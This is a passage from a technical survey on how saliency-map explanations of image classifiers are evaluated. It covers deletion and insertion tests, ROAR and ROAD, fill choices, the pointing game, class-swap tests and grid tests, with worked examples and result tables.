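Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, carried the removal through to the end of the picture and added its mirror image. Their deletion test sets pixels to a constant value in the map's order until nothing is left, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. For example, take a picture with four equal regions and a "boat" probability of 0.9. Removing the regions from most to least salient gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is

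$$0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \tfrac{0}{2}\right) = 0.29$$

The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the sharp pixels, beginning with those the map ranks as most important. With a good map, the class probability rises quickly, so a larger area under the probability curve is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image to avoid the sharp edges that appear when pixels are restored to a plain canvas. If the first restored pixels happened to form an oval, for example, the classifier might label the image "balloon". They argue that blur doesn't work for deletion because a good classifier can infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings and from what the blur leaves.

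They introduced the tests together with a new way of making maps, RISE, which dims thousands of random parts of the picture and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the probability high. These are the results on ImageNet pictures:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
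| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion map | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

The methods rank in the same order in all four columns. The occlusion map is last, as expected from Ancona and colleagues' results. RISE may have an advantage because it blacks out large parts of the image and measures the probability, which is close to what the deletion test does.

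Deletion scores are hard to compare between networks. Petsiuk and colleagues write that scores are better for ResNet-50, as expected of the more accurate classifier. This is true for insertion, but every method has a better deletion score on VGG-16. If a network's confidence drops easily as pixels are removed, the area under its deletion curve will be small whichever map researchers use.

The two tests also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) made maps for MobileNetV2 on grids of different sizes and found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. The paper argues for deletion because its first steps stay close to the original photograph, while insertion starts from an image unlike any photograph. But that advantage applies only to the early steps, and the area under the curve includes all of them, early and late.

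### When any damage will do

In both tests, images unlike the training data can lower the probability regardless of which evidence is lost. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared random noise with Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and other methods, and found that both the lost information and the isolation of the remaining pixels contribute to the fall in probability.

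In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures still contained most of the information needed for the task, since neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other, but the original network could no longer use it.

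### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore made retraining part of the test, which they call ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Make a saliency map for every picture in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training pictures.
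4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

A faster fall in accuracy indicates a better map. The team compared each method with two controls that don't depend on the classifier, a random ranking and an edge detector. They trained five networks for each combination of 18 rankings, five levels of damage and three datasets, for a total of 1,350 networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, because ImageNet would have required too much retraining.

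Three popular methods, the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the picture, did worse than a single map. Only two methods, both related to SmoothGrad, clearly beat the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

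How well ROAR measures faithfulness is disputed, because it tests the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the one the map explains. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a faithful map will highlight the water, and ROAR will remove it from every picture. The retrained network then learns to recognise hulls and sails instead, so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network is a different one. They argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed pixels, while the absence of a fall may mean either that those pixels were useless or that other pixels carry the same information. On this reading, a good ROAR score is evidence that a map is faithful, but a bad score is little evidence that it is not.

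The team's own artificial test illustrates the difficulty. They generated points with 16 features according to

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

where $z$ determines the label $y$, $\eta$ is a disturbance shared by all the features, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Only the first four entries of $a$ differ from zero, so only four features carry information about the label. The team then removed the other twelve first, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, and the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had gone.

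Hooker and colleagues take this as a success for ROAR. But the original model, being linear, can use the twelve features to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the four informative features, which gives a cleaner reading of $z$. Removing the twelve damages that model, and retraining hides the damage because the new model can estimate $\eta$ from the remaining four. The ranking is wrong about which features carry information on the label but partly right about what the original model relied on. Faithfulness concerns what the model relied on, so this example gives some support to the test without retraining.

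ROAR also seems to reward smoothness. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR to compare methods on CIFAR-10, and Grad-CAM scored slightly better than InputIBA, the method the paper introduces. The researchers suspected that this was because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth. When they blurred the InputIBA maps, the difference disappeared. Blurring adds no information about the classifier, but it makes the removed pixels form solid areas, which are harder to fill in from neighbouring pixels than scattered holes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and its successor, ROAD.

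### The shape of the hole

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed region. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a bird and ROAR paints them all in one colour, it leaves a bird-shaped silhouette. After training on thousands of these, the new network can learn to classify birds by their outline, so accuracy stays high and the accurate map looks useless. Rong and colleagues (2022) call this class information leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. It is a second possible reason for the low ROAR scores of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps trace the outlines of objects.

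Their remedy is to make the gaps hard to see. In their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), the procedure is:

1. Remove the pixels that the map ranks highest.
2. Set each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours. Many of those neighbours are missing too, so the values come from solving one system of linear equations for the whole gap.
3. Add a little random noise, since a perfectly smooth area would give the gap away.
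4. Run the original classifier on the filled pictures and record its accuracy.
5. Repeat with larger shares of pixels.

Rong and colleagues checked their fill by training a second network to tell filled pixels from original ones. The network was much worse at this with their fill than with a fixed colour. With their fill, results with and without retraining agreed well enough that they dropped the retraining, which avoids both the extra computation and the objection about testing a different network. They worked mainly on CIFAR-10 with eight methods and report supporting results on Food-101, a collection of food photographs.

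An average of neighbouring pixels can plausibly fill a gap of a few pixels, but across a gap the size of a boat it produces a smooth smear that no camera would record. Small gaps have the opposite problem, because averaging the pixels around a missing bit of water gives something like water, which leaves part of the evidence in the image.

### The fill can change the winner

Samek and colleagues encountered this conflict in 2015. In an appendix, they compared four ways of destroying a region in SUN397 images: two kinds of random colour, the average colour at that position, and blur. The network could still recognise the scene after many steps of blurring, and the average colour did not lower the score abruptly either. The random colours worked best by the researchers' standard, although they look the least like a photograph.

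The choice of mask colour can affect how methods rank. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020) introduces a method, ABELE, and tests it by masking pixels in black, grey or white. ABELE was among the best methods with grey or white, but with black it was average on pictures of clothing and poor on handwritten digits. Both sets of images have black backgrounds, so a black mask only removes part of the object, while a grey or white one also adds a visible mark.

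The curves for two methods can also cross, in which case the area under each curve hides the fact that their ranking depends on how many pixels are removed. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* filled the removed regions by inpainting, which extends the surrounding picture into them, and tested three methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients lowered the score fastest at first and then stalled, so it would rank first in a test that stopped early but might not in a longer one. The review connects the early drop with adversarial examples, which are small changes that mislead a network without removing what a person would call evidence.

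### Removing from both ends

Researchers can try to cancel the effect of the fill instead of looking for a perfect one. They remove the pixels twice, once starting with the most salient and once starting with the least salient, and compare the curves. For a good map, the first curve falls immediately and the second stays high for a long time. In the four-region example, suppose that removing the least salient regions first gives 0.88, 0.80, 0.50 and 0. The lower half of the table adds a harsher fill, which lowers the values after the first and second steps by a further 0.10 each and the value after the third by 0.05, in either order.

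| Order and fill | Intact | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most salient first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Least salient first | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Most salient first, harsher fill | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Least salient first, harsher fill | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.60 |

With the harsher fill, the deletion area improves from 0.29 to 0.23, although the map is the same. The gap between the two orders is 0.37 with both fills, because the extra damage lowers both curves equally. A random map gives two random orders, so its expected gap is zero with any fill.

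In *Decoupling pixel flipping and occlusion strategy for consistent XAI benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) introduce *symmetric relevance gain*, which is the area under the curve for least-salient-first removal minus the area for most-salient-first removal. They aim to rank methods independently of how the removed pixels are replaced.

The cancellation is exact only if the fill itself lowers the probability equally in both removal orders. But a probability already near zero can't fall much further, so a harsh fill lowers the upper curve more than the lower one and the gap shrinks. Samek and colleagues had used nearly the same quantity, the area between the perturbation curves, to choose between fills, and found it much larger for random colours than for blur. The size of the gap therefore varies with the fill, and symmetric relevance gain can at best make the ranking of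 methods vary less.

Researchers now use both orders, though not always to compare maps. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) compares two vision transformers by masking patches of bird photographs with the median training colour, starting from either the most or the least salient. The transformer first trained to write captions lost confidence faster when its most salient patches were masked. The one trained only to classify was slightly more robust to losing its least salient patches. These results depend on how well each network copes with masked patches in general, as well as on which parts of the image it uses.

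### One classifier, several verdicts

The breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* varied the test while keeping the classifier fixed. The classifier, a vision transformer, sorts scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", and the researchers evaluated the maps on 116 test samples. They removed patches in four ways. Three repaint the patch: in a black or a white beyond the range of real scans, or in the darkest value found in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patch out of the transformer's calculations. These are some of the deletion areas, where lower is better:

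| Map | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, which control how much each patch draws on the others. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

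The study concludes that rankings depend strongly on what replaces the removed pixels. The evidence for this is thin at the top of the ranking, where the two leading methods change places but their confidence intervals overlap with every replacement. The difference between the leaders and the random map changes far more, from 0.009 with black patches to 0.176 with attention masking. With black patches, the test can therefore hardly distinguish a good map from an arbitrary one, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. The researchers prefer attention masking for this reason, but it is only available for transformers.

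The choice of class made a larger difference. Grad-CAM explains one chosen class, while maps made from attention weights alone are the same for all classes. To compare them on equal terms, the team averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class wouldn't cancel. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random map's 0.512, and it fell from joint first to last among the real maps. A map from the last attention layer scored 0.407. Part of Grad-CAM's lead over attention maps therefore comes from explaining a specific class. But nobody uses the averaged version in practice, so its score is weak evidence about ordinary Grad-CAM.

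The study identifies granularity, the size of the pieces removed, as another choice that can alter the outcome, but doesn't vary it. The ROAR experiments suggest why granularity should matter. Removing scattered single pixels disturbs the whole picture but takes away little information, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Removing a block of the same total area takes away more information while disturbing less of the picture. A test that removes single pixels therefore damages an image differently when it follows a fine map, such as one from Guided Backpropagation, than when it follows a coarse one, such as one from Grad-CAM, even if both maps mark the same object.

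Testers also have to choose how much of the curve to count. The two leading methods tie over the whole curve. Over the first 30%, Gradient Attention Rollout has an area of 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117, again with overlapping intervals.

### A sharper map with a worse score

Applied researchers have begun to run these tests themselves. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that gives positions within a feature map different weights, on a small convolutional network that recognises 38 hand signs with 96.37% accuracy. Grad-CAM++ drew compact maps around the fingers, whereas Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little beyond. The team ran deletion and insertion tests on 200 test images, with blurred pixels as the fill and a random ranking as the control.

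| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

The broader maps scored better on both tests, and the researchers judged them more faithful. They argue that the network gathers evidence from the whole hand, so a map confined to the fingers leaves some of it out. A bias towards spread-out maps could explain the insertion result but not the deletion result, since *Making Sense of Dependence* found that deletion favours sharp maps.

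Another of their measures is weaker evidence. They dimmed each picture according to its map, leaving only the marked parts visible, and the network's confidence dropped on average by 97.4% for Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% for Grad-CAM. A compact map leaves most of the picture dark, so a large drop is likely even if the map marks the most important pixels.

The random control had a deletion area of 0.211, so blurring arbitrary pixels also destroyed the network's confidence early. Some of that fall must come from the damage itself, which may also contribute to the fall in Grad-CAM's deletion curve. The control doesn't match the Grad-CAM map in shape, because a random ranking scatters the damage over the picture while Grad-CAM removes a solid area. Moving each Grad-CAM map to another part of the picture would give a closer comparison.

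### From one image to the next

All these areas are averages over many pictures, and a method that wins on average may lose on the picture in front of the user. Tomsett and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, asked how consistently a score ranks the methods from image to image. They borrowed a statistic from psychological testing, where it measures whether several raters agree, and treated each image as a rater that ranks the saliency methods:

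$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between the images' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's $\alpha$ is 1 if every image gives the same ranking, 0 if the rankings are random, and negative if they disagree systematically. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the observed disagreement is 80% of that expected by chance.

Tomsett and colleagues found significant inconsistencies, according to *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023), a follow-up that tries to raise $\alpha$ by changing how the classifier learns. They note that when $\alpha$ is low, the ranking for a new image is largely unpredictable. An average over thousands of images can still be stable, which is enough for someone choosing a default method but of little use to a doctor who wants to know which of two maps to believe for one scan.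 A low $\alpha$ also doesn't prove that the score is noisy, since different methods may really be better on different images.

A different kind of score can give higher values of $\alpha$. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, joined four photographs into a mosaic and measured how much of a map's positive importance fell on those of the chosen class. For ResNet-50, $\alpha$ reached 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all ImageNet classes. For VGG-11, it stayed below 0.6. Consistency is necessary for a valid score but doesn't guarantee one. The team points out that a map that marks a single pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score every time.

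## Class discrimination measured by computation

Suppose a photograph shows a cat beside a dog, and a user asks for a saliency map for each class. If the classifier recognises each animal by its own features, each map should mark the matching animal. Deletion and insertion tests don't check this directly, because they use one map and one class score at a time. A method that marked both animals in every map could do fairly well on them, since removing both animals lowers both scores.

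Researchers can measure class discrimination without asking people which class a map explains. They check where a map's highest point falls, compare the maps for two classes in one image, or build images from parts whose classes they know.

### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, the work that introduced c-MWP, devised a test they called the pointing game:

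1. Take an image and a class that annotators have marked in it.
2. Make the saliency map for that class and find its highest point.
3. Count a hit if the point lies on a marked object of that class, and a miss otherwise.
4. Compute the accuracy for each class, and average over the classes.

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\#\mathrm{Hits}}{\#\mathrm{Hits} + \#\mathrm{Misses}}$$

They widened each marked region by 15 pixels so that coarse maps such as CAM's wouldn't lose for lack of resolution. They used 4,952 images from PASCAL VOC 2007 and about 40,000 from COCO, a collection of more crowded scenes with 80 object classes. As a control, they always pointed at the centre of the image. They also reported a difficult subset, in which the named object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. These are the accuracies, in percent, for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network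 from 2014:

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Plain gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| MWP | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| c-MWP | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

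c-MWP subtracts the map for the opposite answer from the MWP map, which adds about 12 points on the difficult VOC images. A similar subtraction raises Deconvolution from 49.4% to 67.7% on the same images. So Deconvolution maps contain information about the class, but what they share with the map for the opposite answer obscures it.

The centre control shows how easy the full VOC set is, and maps that hardly depend on the class can also do well on it. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) reports pointing-game results on VOC 2007 with VGG-16, using each method's best layer. Guided Backpropagation scored 75.8% on all images and 53.0% on the difficult ones, against 86.6% and 74.0% for Grad-CAM. When an image contains only one class, a map scores a hit by finding the object, whichever class the user names. When it contains a cat and a dog that don't overlap, identical maps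 for the two classes can still score one hit and one miss. Counting an image as a success only if both maps hit would remove that half credit.

The pointing game uses a single point, so the score doesn't depend on how much of the object the map covers or what else it marks. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues drew a box around the marked region and compared it with the annotators' box. The error rate was 57.0% for c-MWP and 38.7% for MWP, the reverse of their order in the pointing game. c-MWP tends to mark only an object's most distinctive part. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, measured how much of a map's bright area lies on the object. RISE and Grad-CAM had similar scores in the pointing game, 0.750 and 0.754, but on this measure RISE scored 0.217 and Grad-CAM 0.577.

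The original game also tests only classes that are in the picture, so it never penalises a method for producing a map with high values for an absent class. Selvaraju and colleagues instead made maps for the five classes that a GoogLeNet fine-tuned on COCO ranked most likely. They treated a class as rejected if its map's highest value stayed below a threshold, and counted rejecting an absent class as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%.

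c-MWP has a handicap in this version. It distributes a total probability of 1 however low the class score is, so the height of its peak says little about whether the class is present. Selvaraju and colleagues observed that it highlights arbitrary regions for absent classes. But a good score here needn't come from good pointing. If two of the five classes are present, for example, a method that rejects everything already gets 60%.

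Both versions assume that the classifier relies on the object. A faithful map from the classifier that recognises boats by the water would count as a miss whenever its peak fell on the lake. Zhang and colleagues show two such cases, in which the map for "sink" peaks on the faucet and the map for "skis" peaks on the ski poles. They attribute both to the network, because these objects often appeared together in its training images. Li and colleagues point out that a poor score can mean either that the map failed or that the classifier never learned the object, and the game provides no way to tell which.

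Li and colleagues also searched for images where ResNet-50 gave a class a high score and the Grad-CAM map missed the object but still did well on the insertion test. The last condition filters out maps that are simply bad. In the images they found, the evidence for "person" was a horse or a motorbike, and the evidence for "tennis racket" was the court. The network also detected a person in a picture that contained only a motorbike, which supports the conclusion that it treats motorbikes as evidence of people, without relying on a map.

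### Swapping the class

A class-swap test needs no annotations. It keeps the image and the network fixed, makes maps for two classes, and measures how similar they are. Rebuffi and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, and compared the maps for the classes to which VGG-16 gave the highest and lowest probability. In one picture, of a corgi at a fence, the lowest-probability class was "black widow spider". Since the picture contains no spider, they expected the spider map to be uninformative and the rank correlation between the two maps to be near zero.

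For Guided Backpropagation and MWP, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer tested. c-MWP came closest to zero. Grad-CAM and two other methods that add up signed contributions across feature maps had negative correlations.

Li and colleagues ran the same comparison with Pearson correlation and averaged it over VOC 2012 and COCO, and over ResNet-50 and VGG-16:

| Method | Mean correlation, most and least likely class |
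|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.990 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.516 |
| Plain gradient | 0.461 |
| c-MWP | 0.226 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| Occlusion map | −0.099 |
| RISE | −0.239 |

In all the studies, Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly change with the class, while Grad-CAM's do. Rebuffi and colleagues want the correlation between maps for different classes to be close to zero, while Li and colleagues accept anything near or below zero. A negative correlation can be correct. If the corgi's ears raise the "corgi" score and lower the "spider" score, a faithful signed map for "spider" should be lowest where the corgi map is highest. In a network with only two classes whose scores are exact opposites, the correct correlation between signed maps would be −1.

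Signs also matter for the plain gradient because its map shows absolute values. A pixel that raises one class's score and lowers the other's by the same amount looks equally bright in both maps, even though the network distinguishes the classes at that pixel. This may account for part of a positive correlation like the 0.461 in the table.

A low correlation doesn't make a map good, since two maps of random noise would also have a correlation of about zero. Li and colleagues therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. As a remedy for high correlations, Rebuffi and colleagues propose training the network for one small step towards the chosen class before computing the map. This weakened the correlation for nearly all methods, but partly by making the map for the least likely class look more random. Although the researchers wanted that result for a class absent from the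 picture, such as a spider, it doesn't show that the maps for a cat and a dog in the same picture would become more accurate.

Comparing the most and least likely classes is also an easy test, because a method could pass it by producing a strong map for any plausible class and a blank one for any implausible class, even if it couldn't distinguish the cat from the dog. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, found something like this in Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of relevance propagation. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they used VGG-19 to make maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the maps. The average distance was larger for Deep Taylor decomposition than for Guided Backpropagation, but this was due to blank maps rather than class discrimination. In individual pictures, the two maps were either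 almost identical or one was zero everywhere because its class had a negative score.

### Differences that scaling hides

Guided Backpropagation's maps for different classes are not quite identical. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, fine-tuned VGG-16 on VOC 2012, selected images with several labelled classes, and compared the maps for each pair of classes. They first reduced every map to two values, marked or unmarked. The share of pixels on which the two maps agreed was close to 1 for every pair. They then compared the average values of the original maps:

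$$\mathrm{Avg\text{-}Diff} = \frac{|\mathrm{Avg}_1 - \mathrm{Avg}_2|}{\max(\mathrm{Avg}_1, \mathrm{Avg}_2)}$$

This ranged from 0 to 0.8, so the average of one map could be as little as a fifth of the other's. Software usually rescales each map to the full range of colours before displaying it, which hides such a difference.

A difference in averages is weak evidence of class discrimination. If the dog map is the cat map with every value divided by five, the Avg-Diff is 0.8, but both maps rank the pixels identically, and neither shows which animal is which. The test should be whether the pattern still differs after rescaling. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 6, 3 and 1 in the cat map and 0, 2, 2 and 1 in the dog map. Both maps mark the same three pixels, but dividing each map by its total gives 0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the cat and 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the dog. The second pixel counts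 relatively more for "cat", and the last two count relatively more for "dog".

Gu and Tresp turned this subtraction into a method. They divide each colour channel by its total, subtract one class's map from the other's, and keep the positive part. To test it, they took adversarial images that had misled the network and altered the pixels that each method marked as evidence for the wrong answer. Accuracy recovered more with their maps than with maps from the other methods they tried, so the small differences carry some information about the class. But Pearson correlation ignores overall scale, so the 0.99 that Li and colleagues measured for Guided Backpropagation means the patterns differ very little before subtraction.

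### The two most likely classes

A harder comparison uses the two classes that the network finds hardest to choose between. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, made maps for the most likely and the second most likely class, kept the brightest 5% of pixels in each, and computed the overlap:

$$F = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{k}$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two sets of brightest pixels and $k$ is the number of pixels in each. The overlap $F$ is 1 if the sets are the same and 0 if they share no pixels. Two random sets would overlap by about 5%.

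For each method and network, they then used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median overlap was below 50%. The test subtracts 0.5 from each image's overlap and ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. It then compares the sum of the ranks for images below 0.5 with the sum for images above. For example, five images might have overlaps of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70. The four below 0.5 have ranks 5, 4, 2 and 1, totaling 12, and the one above has rank 3. If the true median were 0.5 and the differences symmetric around it, a result at least this lopsided in the same direction would have probability 5/32. This gives a $p$-value of about 0.16, too high to conclude that the median is below 50%.

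Williamson and colleagues drew 1,000 ImageNet pictures for each network and kept the ones that network classified correctly. A small $p$-value means that the overlap tends to be below 50%, and a value near 1 means that it tends to be above 50%.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
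| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

All six methods are variants of CAM. Grad-CAM passes on only one of the four networks, although it did well in the study where the alternative was the least likely class. The studies measure similarity differently, but the choice of classes probably explains much of the gap between Grad-CAM's results.

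The $p$-values don't measure how much the maps overlap. With several hundred images, a median overlap of 45% could give a tiny $p$-value, although that is nine times the overlap expected by chance. Blank maps can also distort the result, because a blank map has no meaningful top 5%. Score-CAM passes on ResNet-50, yet Williamson and colleagues describe its maps in their ResNet examples as often identical or absent.

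DenseNet-201 seems to be the exception among the networks, but this depends on the layer. Williamson and colleagues made their saliency maps from its last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels (feature maps) were active on average for most classes. They suggest that these few channels are highly specific to each class. When they instead used the normalisation layer just before the classifier, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed, and Grad-CAM's $p$-value rose from below 0.0001 to 1. A simpler explanation for the first result is that the last convolution in the standard DenseNet-201 produces only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that the classifier uses. A saliency map made there leaves out over 98% of them, so the normalisation layer is the better place to judge Grad-CAM.

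Grad-CAM's results depend on the layer in other networks too. Rebuffi and colleagues found that at most layers of ResNet-50 before the last convolutional one, it did worse in the pointing game than always choosing the centre of the image. They attribute this to Grad-CAM's use of a single weight for each feature map. If an early feature map responds to fur on both animals, no single weight can make it mark only the cat.

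A large overlap is not clearly a fault. Most ImageNet pictures have one main object, and the network's second choice is often something similar. For a photograph of a chameleon, it may be another lizard, and both scores then depend on the same animal. A map meant to show what supports a class should mark that animal for both classes. The maps need to differ only if they are meant to show why the network scores one class above the other. Gu and Tresp likewise say that their subtraction explains the difference between two scores, while other methods explain where each score comes from.

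CASE answers the contrastive question. It takes the gradient $g$ of the chosen class's score and the average gradient $m$ of the three classes the network most often confuses with it, and removes from $g$ the part that points in the same direction as $m$:

$$g_{\text{CASE}} = g - \frac{g \cdot m}{m \cdot m}\, m$$

The rest of the calculation resembles Grad-CAM. Since CASE removes what competing classes share, its low overlap follows almost directly from its design. Williamson and colleagues therefore also removed the 5% of pixels that were brightest in each map and measured the fall in the network's confidence. On ResNet-50, confidence fell by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, which was not a significant difference. On VGG-19, it fell by 0.132 with CASE, significantly less than with LayerCAM (0.154) or Score-CAM (0.147), both of which had failed the overlap test on that network. The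 score therefore does not always depend most on the evidence that distinguishes two classes.

### Grids of images

Researchers can avoid ambiguous photographs by making their own. In the grid test of Böhle and colleagues, they tile several images of different classes into one large image, ask for the map of one class, and measure how much of it falls in the right tile:

$$L = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{right tile}} A^{+}(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{whole grid}} A^{+}(p)}$$

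$A^{+}(p)$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero. A map that is the same for all classes scores 25% on average on a 2 × 2 grid when the test targets each tile in turn. Fresz and colleagues use the same idea in their mosaics.

The grid test is fairer than the pointing game to a classifier that relies on context. A map that marks the water around a boat still gets full credit, because the water is in the same tile as the boat. This also makes the test less demanding, since it can't detect errors within a tile. Nor does it entirely solve the problem that the correct map is unknown. An ordinary classifier receives the whole grid, so the dog tile may affect the "cat" score, for example by lowering it. A map that marks the dog tile may then be faithful, although the test counts this as an error.

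*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) deals with this by changing the network's connections. In its DiFull setting, the network processes each tile separately and the score for a class depends on only one tile, so any importance a map gives the other tiles must be an error. A second setting, DiPart, disconnects the tiles only at the final classification stage, so convolutional filters near a tile's border can still take in part of the neighbouring tile. The paper found that this makes little difference with VGG-11 and ResNet-18, since only a narrow strip outside the correct tile receives any importance. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports the same for VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

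Plain gradients pass the DiFull test automatically, because the gradient is exactly zero wherever a pixel can't affect the score. Grad-CAM can fail it. Suppose a feature map for fur has the value 3 in the cat tile and 2 in the dog tile, and the "cat" score depends only on the cat tile. The derivative is 1 in the cat tile and 0 in the dog tile, and Grad-CAM averages these to a weight of 0.5 for the whole feature map. The heatmap is then 1.5 in the cat tile and 1.0 in the dog tile, so 40% of the importance falls on the dog tile, which can't affect the score.

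DiFull can identify these errors with certainty, but only for an altered network and an artificial image. A method with a perfect score attributes nothing to disconnected parts of the image, but it may still fail to separate a cat and a dog whose features mix inside an ordinary network.

### Why some maps ignore the class

Several methods produce nearly the same map for every class because of how they send the signal backwards. MWP, for example, starts with a signal at the chosen class and passes it down through positive weights only. In a network with two units per layer, each step might multiply the signal by

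$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the signal for "cat" start as (1, 0) and the signal for "dog" as (0, 1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, rises quickly:

| Layers passed | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
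| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

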